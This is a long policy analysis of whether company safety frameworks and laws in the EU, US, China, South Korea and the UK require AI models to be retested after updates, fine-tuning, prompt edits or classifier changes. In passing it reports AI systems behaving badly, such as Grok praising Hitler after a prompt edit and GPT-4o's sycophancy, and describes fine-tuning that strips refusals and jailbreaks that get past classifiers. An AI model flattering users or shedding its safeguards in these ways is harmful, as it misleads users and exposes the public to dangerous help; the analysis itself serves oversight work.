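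Under the framework, if OpenAI fine-tunes or quantizes a model that was below the High threshold, or distils it (trains a smaller model to imitate it), the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think it has become much more capable. Studies by Qi and colleagues and by Kadadekar found that fine-tuning and quantization can weaken refusals without adding any capability. The exemption makes sense for catastrophic risks, since a model that knows little about weapons doesn't become a serious threat just because it refuses less. But it would not help a company catch an update that made a model more willing to assist with fraud.

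OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but it appears not to have published a new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a newer process in which the company evaluates models and safeguards during research, during use by its own staff and before external release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Editing the system prompt of a product already on sale wouldn't move the model to a new stage, so this rule alone would not require a review.

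OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet European and Californian rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework commits OpenAI to reconsidering the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations make the model riskier. This rule covers updates more clearly than the Preparedness Framework does, although it too applies to reports rather than tests.

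### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind promises to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That could include updates after launch, but the phrase doesn't specify a deadline or how large a change would require a test. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement but criticizes its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

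Meta's counterpart, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, sets evaluation methods and deployment thresholds for the company's most advanced models. Meta reports that it tested Muse Spark, released in April 2026, both before and after adding safeguards. Repeating both sets of tests after an update would help show whether any increase in harmful answers came from a worse model or worse safeguards.

xAI has made the broadest claim, that it evaluates all changes to the Grok bot before release. This would include the prompt edits that other companies' rules barely address, and xAI's risk framework counts system prompts as a safeguard. But xAI made the claim while apologizing for its July 2025 failure.

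### How Anthropic replaced its numerical triggers

Anthropic's rules used to contain numbers that an outsider could try to check. The first version of its policy required new tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter deadline had pushed staff to test more often but less thoroughly. That is plausible, but the change also doubled the time an improving model could go without a full assessment.

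Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last edition with these triggers. It required a comprehensive assessment in either of two cases:

- the model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold since the last model to have one
- six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. If computing power and training efficiency each triple, effective compute grows ninefold. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment, but "no further testing is necessary" for a model below this standard.

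The six-month limit would often have come first. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would only triple in six months, short of the fourfold increase that required a new test. A series of small updates could still reach that threshold, because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed. Six updates that each raised effective compute by 30% might all look minor, but together they would multiply it by 4.8.

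Both triggers were poor at catching damage to safeguards. An update that weakened a model's refusals without improving its abilities would not have set off the first, and would have set off the second only if six months happened to have passed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system in February with regular Risk Reports and public safety goals. The current version also requires a separate analysis when a model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. A system card counts as a public analysis, so each release can become the baseline for the next. A series of small capability gains might therefore never trigger a separate analysis, although the next regular report would still cover the models.

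Anthropic says it rewrote its rules because of competition. It had promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument explains why Anthropic weakened its promises about safeguards, but it has little bearing on how often a company should test its own models.

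Outside reaction was mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, and that the result will depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For updates, the new rules have a firmer schedule and wider coverage, but whether Anthropic must do an unscheduled analysis now depends on what it considers "significantly" more capable.

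### What did developers publish?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This was consistent with OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which committed the company to publishing its findings with each frontier model release. But OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier. GPT-4.1 was also a new model, so customers couldn't assume that GPT-4o's test results applied to it.

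The table covers ten releases and updates from 2025 and 2026. They are examples chosen from four companies, mostly OpenAI, so they can't show how often the industry publishes safety reports.

| Release or update | Safety report | What the developer disclosed about testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No system card | No red teaming in a card |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | None | General checks, but no safety results or red teaming |
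| GPT-5, October 2025 update | Addendum, 24 days after release | Replayed known jailbreaks and ran new tests on vulnerable users |
| Grok 4.1 | Model card | Corrected an error in earlier reporting |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card | Compared its safety with Gemini 3 Pro's |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | System card | Identified the released snapshot, but took some danger scores from the highest of several internal versions |
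| GPT-5.3 Instant | System card | New conversations with simulated adversarial users, and a comparison with its predecessor |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | System card | New attacks by government and private testers, and an automated search for jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 updates | Separate card | Distinguished the July and August versions of models with the same names |
| Claude Fable 5, narrower biology classifier | Announcement | Reported fewer unnecessary blocks, but no attack success rate |

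Models with a new version number often came with a safety report, but GPT-4.1 did not. Updates under an existing name varied more. The reports in the sample also contained very different kinds of evidence. The GPT-5.6 card describes people searching for new ways past the safeguards, while the October 2025 addendum relied partly on jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about.

A missing report doesn't prove that the developer ran no tests. OpenAI says it tested its warmer GPT-5 for sycophancy, but it published no figures. It may have tested GPT-4.1 as thoroughly as models that received a system card. Customers can't give OpenAI credit for tests they know nothing about, but the missing card doesn't show that it broke its own rules.

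A published report doesn't prove that the developer tested the exact version customers use. For Opus 4.7, the developer took the highest score from several internal versions, which is a cautious way to estimate how dangerous the model might be. That method wouldn't suit tests of refusals, because a high score from one internal version could hide a weakness in the released one.

Some evidence of testing appears only when a developer withholds a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a point release, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Developers can also assess specialized versions separately. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical, after rating GPT-5.6 Cyber as High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

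### Has anyone checked compliance?

Independent assessments have mostly examined what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such an assessment can identify vague or missing commitments, but a company could score well and then ignore its framework. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard comes closer to checking practice because it examined changelogs and safety reports. However, it measured what companies disclose, not whether they followed their own testing rules.

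Besides the three-day delay, Anthropic's own 2024 review found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as asking it to reason step by step, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic (2026) describes these lapses on its policy page and maintains that they posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders have only the company's own assessment of how much they mattered.

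Anthropic now promises to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without judging the quality of its red teaming. Separate outside reviewers would assess the reasoning in a Risk Report, but the policy requires them only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers an extremely capable model and omits important information.

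It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own Preparedness Framework with Astra. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework.

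This doesn't establish that OpenAI broke a promise, since the update was only an expectation. OpenAI may also have met the purpose of the rule, because *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, and OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its monitoring and containment. But it apparently specified the new safeguards outside the framework, which makes it harder for outsiders to determine whether they were in place when the rule required them.

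Vague wording makes compliance harder to judge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes the framework's sections on safeguards for not establishing how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It is also hard to prove that a company wrongly judged a change to be insignificant, especially if the company doesn't publish that judgement.

### Which changes do the rules miss?

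The frameworks are clearest about new models with greater capabilities and much less clear about changes to the system around a model. The table applies the wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's main frameworks to some of these changes. Either company might interpret its rules differently or have stricter internal ones.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | No specific trigger | Covered only if it significantly changes how the company deploys the model |
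| Narrower safety classifier | Must stay above a minimum level of protection, but no specific trigger | Covered if it makes the safeguards report out of date |
| Different fallback model | The next Risk Report covers each model, but need not test the pair | Depends on whether the change is significant |
| Return of an older model | The next Risk Report covers it | Probably not covered if the model is below the danger thresholds |
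| New public jailbreak, with no change to the model | Continuing red teaming and bounties, but no deadline for a retest | A review if OpenAI has reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing |

System prompt edits are easy to overlook because they usually add no capability. Most are harmless, and running a full catastrophe assessment for every edit would waste much effort. However, the frameworks don't include a smaller test for edits that affect refusals.

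Anthropic promises that its classifiers that protect against chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This minimum applies to the biology classifier it narrowed in August 2026, but the previous version may have been much more robust than the first classifiers. If the first classifiers missed 5% of attacks, the previous version missed 1% and the narrower version missed 3%, the narrower version would meet the minimum while letting through three times as many attacks as the previous version.

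Anthropic also wants its internal red teaming to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. A team that good could attack each new classifier before users received it. But Anthropic describes its safety goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and this one doesn't specify which updates the team would have to test.

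## Does the law require a modified model to be tested again?

European Union law comes closest to requiring that a modified model be tested again. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them adversarially, and a code that several large developers have signed requires a new risk assessment before certain updates reach users. California requires a public report on a substantially modified model but does not require any particular test.

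Legal duties to test, report, monitor and undergo audits are easy to confuse, but a developer can report, monitor and pass an audit without anyone having attacked the new version of its model. A duty to test requires the developer to measure or attack the changed model. A duty to report requires it to tell a regulator or the public something, which may be the result of an old test. Monitoring means watching for trouble after release, and in an audit someone checks whether the developer followed its rules.

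### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do many kinds of task and are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider, usually the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU, must evaluate it, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

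That clause doesn't specify when a provider must repeat the tests. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this by treating a model as the same model throughout its life, which begins with its main pre-training run. Anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as further development of that model, so an update is not legally a new model even if it has a new version number.

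This doesn't exempt updates from testing. The Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". It doesn't list those decisions, so it's unclear whether releasing a routine update is one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

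Treating updates as the same model also gives providers of older models extra time to comply with the Act. They have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's life. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is due to leave OpenAI's API before the deadline, so it may never have to comply, however often OpenAI updated it. Under the same interpretation, a newer product built from an old pre-training run might also get the later deadline. Outsiders could rarely check this, because developers seldom disclose which run a product came from.

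### Which updates need a new assessment?

The more detailed rules are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that developers may comply with the Act in other ways. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta declined to sign. The Commission warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

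Under the chapter reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report explains why the company considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The company must update it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include:

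- a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools, such as one caused by further post-training
- a material change in how people use the model or what it is connected to
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- a development that makes earlier evaluations materially less valid
- a condition that the company had itself named as one that would invalidate its reasoning

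A new jailbreak could fall under several of these, although the list doesn't mention jailbreaks. Suppose a company justified releasing a model by reporting that its classifiers stopped nearly every attempt to jailbreak it on biology questions. A public universal jailbreak would seriously weaken that justification even if the model had not changed, while a narrow one that the company blocked within a day might not.

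If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must complete the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. If a discovery such as a new jailbreak is what requires the updated report, the company only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

A full assessment should normally include some adversarial testing. The company must use state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour, and check how well its safeguards withstand jailbreaking. The depth of this check depends on how much the company relies on those safeguards to call the risk acceptable. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the company must normally use independent outside evaluators too.

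But companies don't have to duplicate earlier work that is still appropriate, so they can do much less for a small update than for a new model. Reusing old results is riskier for a retrained model's refusals than for an unchanged classifier, as it is under OpenAI's framework. Under the Code, the company decides, at least initially, which results are still appropriate.

Between full assessments, companies must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose and justify. The trigger points might depend on elapsed time, training compute or a new group of users. A company must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

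### The exemption for similar models

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The company can skip the six-monthly update and the outside evaluation. To qualify, the new version must meet these conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
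- The company knows of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk materially.

A version with weaker refusals could meet all of these conditions. Capability tests can miss weakened refusals, as a measure of text quality did in Kadadekar's compressed models. The last condition would exclude such a model only if the company knew its refusals had weakened, which it might not if it hadn't rerun its refusal tests. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, and the exemption doesn't remove the duty to reassess a deliberate change that undermines the company's justification. But the exemption can remove the outside testers who might have noticed the problem.

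### Monitoring, incidents and secrecy

Signatories must also monitor their models after release. The Code suggests bug bounties, feedback from users, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. For models without the exemption, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can't normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

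This provides some of the legal protection that Abraham and Bucknall proposed for people who test models in good faith. It is narrower than a general right to test, because each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators.

After a serious incident, a company has two to 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. The report is not a test, but the incident may be grounds for a new assessment.

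The public sees little of this, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. For example, Anthropic narrowed Claude Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. If the company's Model Report had relied on the old classifier to justify accepting the risk, and the change materially weakened that justification, the Code required a new assessment before release. Anthropic may have done one and sent it to the AI Office, but readers can't tell from its public announcement.

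### When a customer becomes the provider

The European Commission considers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure can instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

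Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute. Compute is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so for a given model, a third of the compute means about a third of the data. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a customer would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would use 1/500,000 of that amount.

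The compute test is a sensible way to spare small companies from heavy obligations, but it is a poor measure of damage to safeguards. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a small amount of harmless training. Someone who deliberately removed a powerful model's refusals could significantly change its systemic risk with very little compute. It is unsettled whether that person would count as a provider. The guidelines call the one-third test indicative, which leaves room to treat them as one, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third.

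Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to these downstream companies, so the original developer can't use it to argue that an update was too small to assess. The original developer may also be responsible for some of its customers' changes. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help decide who modified a model, and a developer that offers fine-tuning through its API usually keeps that control.

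A company that becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, including adversarial testing.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The rule applies to the finished system, and whether that system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how powerful its model is.

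A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The term means a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This is the Act's clearest requirement to reassess a changed system. But for many high-risk uses the provider does the assessment itself, and the assessment need not involve a red team.

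A provider can reduce the need for new assessments by planning ahead. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and assessed at the start don't count as substantial. But this also gives providers a reason to describe future updates as broadly as regulators will accept.

A supplier's decision could force a company to reassess its system. If a company built a hiring tool on GPT-5.1 and OpenAI then retired the model, moving to a successor might well change the tool's accuracy or robustness. Unless the company had planned for the move, it would probably need a new conformity assessment.

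Other companies can become subject to the provider's duties if they substantially modify a high-risk system, put their own name on one, or give another system a high-risk purpose. The high-risk rules may also affect general chatbots. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, under the draft guidelines a provider that markets a system as broadly useful can't avoid these rules merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

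It is still uncertain how large a change must be to count as a substantial modification. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such modifications when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* came out in June 2026.

### What can the EU enforce now?

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

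So far the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails. Discussions may get problems fixed sooner than a long legal case would, but outsiders may never learn from them how the AI Office interprets a "material" change.

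*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are certain regulated products or safety components of them. Until the date that applies to a system, the rule on substantial modification doesn't require anyone to reassess it.

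The same law added a ban that could affect safety classifiers sooner. From 2 December 2026, it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban concerns output like the sexualized images Grok generated in early 2026. It extends to general-purpose systems whose providers lack reasonable safeguards, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A company that loosened an image filter too far could therefore break the law even if no rule required it to retest the filter.

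### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so updates can bring a model under the law. For example, a model originally trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold if updates used another 2 × 10²⁵.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or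 cause over $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report. This gives a company considerable freedom to set its own threshold, but the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes. A company doesn't have to promise new red teaming, but if its framework promises it after a certain kind of update, skipping it could be a violation.

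California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to need a framework, so damage to its reputation may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it also relies on published frameworks and reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

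Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits. An audit could reveal that a company ignored its own rules on testing updates, which the company's own report might not. But a yearly audit is too infrequent to act as a check on each release. An auditor would have examined most of GPT-4o's updates long after they reached users.

Congress has passed no general requirement to retest a modified model, and presidential action is a weak substitute. An executive order, including the one of June 2026, instructs federal agencies and can bind private companies only through existing legal powers, such as the export controls the government used against Fable 5. The accord technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it would not in itself be illegal. A company that misled customers about its testing could still face a claim under consumer protection law.

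### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China has the most direct wording on updates. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, tells providers to organize another security assessment after important updates or upgrades to a model, but doesn't define "important". Providers use the document in the assessments they submit when registering public AI services, though it is not itself a law. The assessments mainly concern illegal and politically sensitive content, so passing one reveals little about whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

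China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the problem by means such as retraining, and report it. The rules don't specify a test of the corrected model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the government. This includes the period after an update, but the Act has no rule for which updates need a new assessment. The government can order a company to comply and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it refuses, but has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

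The United Kingdom has no law requiring developers to retest frontier models, and AISI tests them by agreement. But the Online Safety Act covers search engines and services on which users share content. Before significantly changing the design or operation of such a service, its provider must carry out a further assessment of the risks from illegal content. X is such a service, so a major change to how Grok replies there could require an assessment. The provider could complete it without red teaming Grok. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine providers up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

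### The rules compared

In nearly every case the company decides first whether a change is big enough to matter, and a regulator can disagree only if it finds out about the change.

| Rule | Trigger after release | Duty | Who judges | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | A material change in the model, its use or the evidence | Test, and report to the AI Office | The company, then the Commission | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
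| EU, modified models | Indicatively, using over a third of the original compute | Document the modification; also test if the model has systemic risk | The modifying company, then the Commission | The same | The same |
| EU, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | New conformity assessment | The provider, then national authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
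| California, SB 53 | A substantially modified frontier model | Publish a report and follow the company's framework | The developer, then the attorney general | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | The developer, then the state | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China, 2024 technical document | An important update or upgrade | New security assessment | The provider, then regulators | February 2024 | None of its own |
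| South Korea, AI Basic Act | None specified, as the duty is continuous | Assess risks and report | The operator, then the government | January 2026 | 30 million won |
| UK, Online Safety Act | A significant change to a covered service | New risk assessment, not necessarily a test | The provider, then Ofcom | 2025 | 10% of revenue or £18 million |

### Three invented changes

Suppose a developer released a closed chatbot in the EU and California in 2026. The developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU's Code. It now plans to add a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter, retrain its biology classifier to block fewer requests, and post-train the model further to make it better at coding. No court has ruled on cases like these, so the answers below apply the wording of the rules.

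| Change | EU Code | California's SB 53 | China's technical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt edit | Probably no full assessment | Almost certainly no report | Probably no new assessment |
| Classifier that blocks less | Probably a full assessment before release, if the company relied on the classifier to justify the risk | **Unsettled:** the classifier may not be part of the "model" | **Unsettled:** the rule refers to updates of the model |
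| Post-training for coding | Full assessment before release if the change is material, which is likely for a large gain | Report if the developer's own criteria count it as substantial | Probably a new assessment if the update is important |

The prompt edit is the easiest case, but it isn't entirely clear. The Code requires the Model Report to include the system prompt, so even a harmless edit makes the AI Office's copy out of date. The Code doesn't specify whether the company must correct the report immediately or can wait for the next regular update. The edit's content matters too. The edit that made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations was also short, but a regulator could reasonably consider it a material change in the model's behaviour. A company can't know whether its edit is harmless or material without running at least a small test.

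The Code's examples of reasons to update a Model Report don't explicitly include a weaker safeguard, but the general rule should cover the weaker classifier if the company's justification depended on it. The Code also treats a material loss of effectiveness as a reason to review the company's whole safety framework. It is harder to say how much weaker the classifier must be for these rules to apply. If it used to miss 1% of dangerous requests and now misses 2%, the company could say that the share it catches fell from 99% to 98%, while a regulator could say that twice as many dangerous requests get through.

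SB 53 is harder to apply to the classifier. If a separate classifier is not part of the frontier model, loosening it doesn't produce a modified model, so no new report is due. The developer must still follow its published framework. If it explicitly promised there to keep the classifier at a certain strength, it would have to do so, but a vague promise to maintain appropriate safeguards would be much harder to enforce.

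The coding update is the strongest case for a new assessment in the EU. The Code names further post-training as a possible cause of a material change, and training a model to code better can also make it better at hacking, a systemic risk that every signatory must consider. If the company's tests show only a slight improvement, it might decide that its existing justification still holds. The Code would then not require a full assessment before release, even if the same training had weakened the model's refusals in a way that the coding tests couldn't detect.

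## How much testing should each kind of update get?

Company rules and laws mostly leave developers to decide how thoroughly to test an update. Researchers, software companies and regulators have proposed or considered four approaches: testing before every change, testing riskier updates more thoroughly, releasing updates gradually with a way to reverse them quickly, and testing on a fixed schedule.

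### Testing before every change

*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for businesses, treats a prompt edit like a code change, so each edit needs its own evaluation run before release. A new model requires retesting every prompt because it may respond differently to the same words. If the model and prompts change at once, the developer should test the new model with the old prompts first, then introduce the new prompts, so that any fault is easier to trace.

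*A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for companies that make medical AI, also counts any modification as a new version of the model. But it asks them to repeat only the original measurements, not the whole evaluation. These supporters of testing every change don't demand new red teaming each time.

Their best argument is that developers are bad at predicting which changes are harmless. One line asking for shorter messages made Claude Code worse, and a few obsolete lines led Grok to praise Hitler.

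The main objection is delay, which does the most damage when the update is itself a safety fix. Suppose a public jailbreak produces 50 harmful answers a day and the developer has a classifier ready that blocks it. Waiting one day for a regression test would allow 50 more harmful answers. Waiting for a full assessment of 20 business days, the minimum appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code, would allow about 1,400.

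Heavy testing can also discourage updates. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers in Europe to sell medical AI that never changes, although a static model's accuracy can decline as patients and clinical practice change. A chatbot developer that stopped updating its model for the same reason would leave known jailbreaks unfixed.

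### Scaling the tests to the risk

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is, and how broad a claim the developer wants to make. An update casts doubt only on evidence whose assumptions it changes. For example, a developer that replaces a model can keep its grading rules but needs fresh evidence about the new model's answers. Under this approach, developers save the most thorough tests for changes such as loosening a weapons filter.

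The amount of testing should also depend on whether an update makes a classifier stricter or looser. A mistake in tightening a classifier will most likely make it block more harmless requests, which the developer can measure and correct after release. A mistake in loosening one could release dangerous information. It is therefore reasonable to release a stricter classifier after a short test but require a long test before releasing a looser one.

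Deciding how much to test an update is difficult because the developer has to judge its risk before seeing the test results. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) measured how well an update's purpose predicts its effects. They declared in advance which subject each update should affect, then compared the old and new models' answers, mainly to multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. When they used a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning to teach a model one field or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were in the declared subject.

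Ordinary accuracy scores could hide an update's effects outside its own subject. Medical and legal updates to the two main models changed overall accuracy on other subjects by at most 1.3 points, yet 7% to 13% of the answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong. A developer that tested only medical answers after a medical update would have missed most of what changed.

It would be safer to scale the testing to a measured change. *RADE* (2026) proposes giving the old and new versions the same requests and calculating

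D = share of requests for which the two versions choose a different outcome

Developers can compare the outcome of each request before and after an update, such as whether the model answers, declines, involves a person or authorizes an action. They can then inspect the requests whose outcome changed. They also need to grade the content of the answers, because an answer can become more dangerous without the outcome changing.

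A large D isn't necessarily bad, because a useful update is supposed to change something. Usama and Qadir describe an update that targeted 8.9% of requests and changed 23.7% of the decisions on them. Even if it had changed nothing else, D would have been 0.089 × 0.237, or about 2.1%. Developers should therefore count intended and unintended changes separately.

### Light testing, gradual release and rollback

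The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a version of this approach for medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Its August 2026 discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* proposes that manufacturers correct a device or roll it back if its outputs become too unstable.

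Lighter testing before release lets safety fixes arrive quickly, and real users expose faults that testers didn't imagine. In an invented example, a product has 10 million conversations a day, an update causes a failure in one of every 10,000, and a monitor catches 20% of the failures.

| Share of traffic with the update | Conversations a day | Failures a day | Failures flagged a day |
|---|---|---|---|
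| 1% | 100,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 million | 100 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 million | 1,000 | 200 |

At 1% of traffic, the monitor has about an 86% chance of flagging at least one failure on the first day and a 98% chance within two days. The first flag would come much sooner after a full release, but in both cases about five failures would occur, on average, by the time the monitor caught one. A small release reduces the number of failures that occur after the first flag. If the developer needs a day to investigate and roll back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, about ten more failures occur at 1% of traffic, compared with 1,000 at full release.

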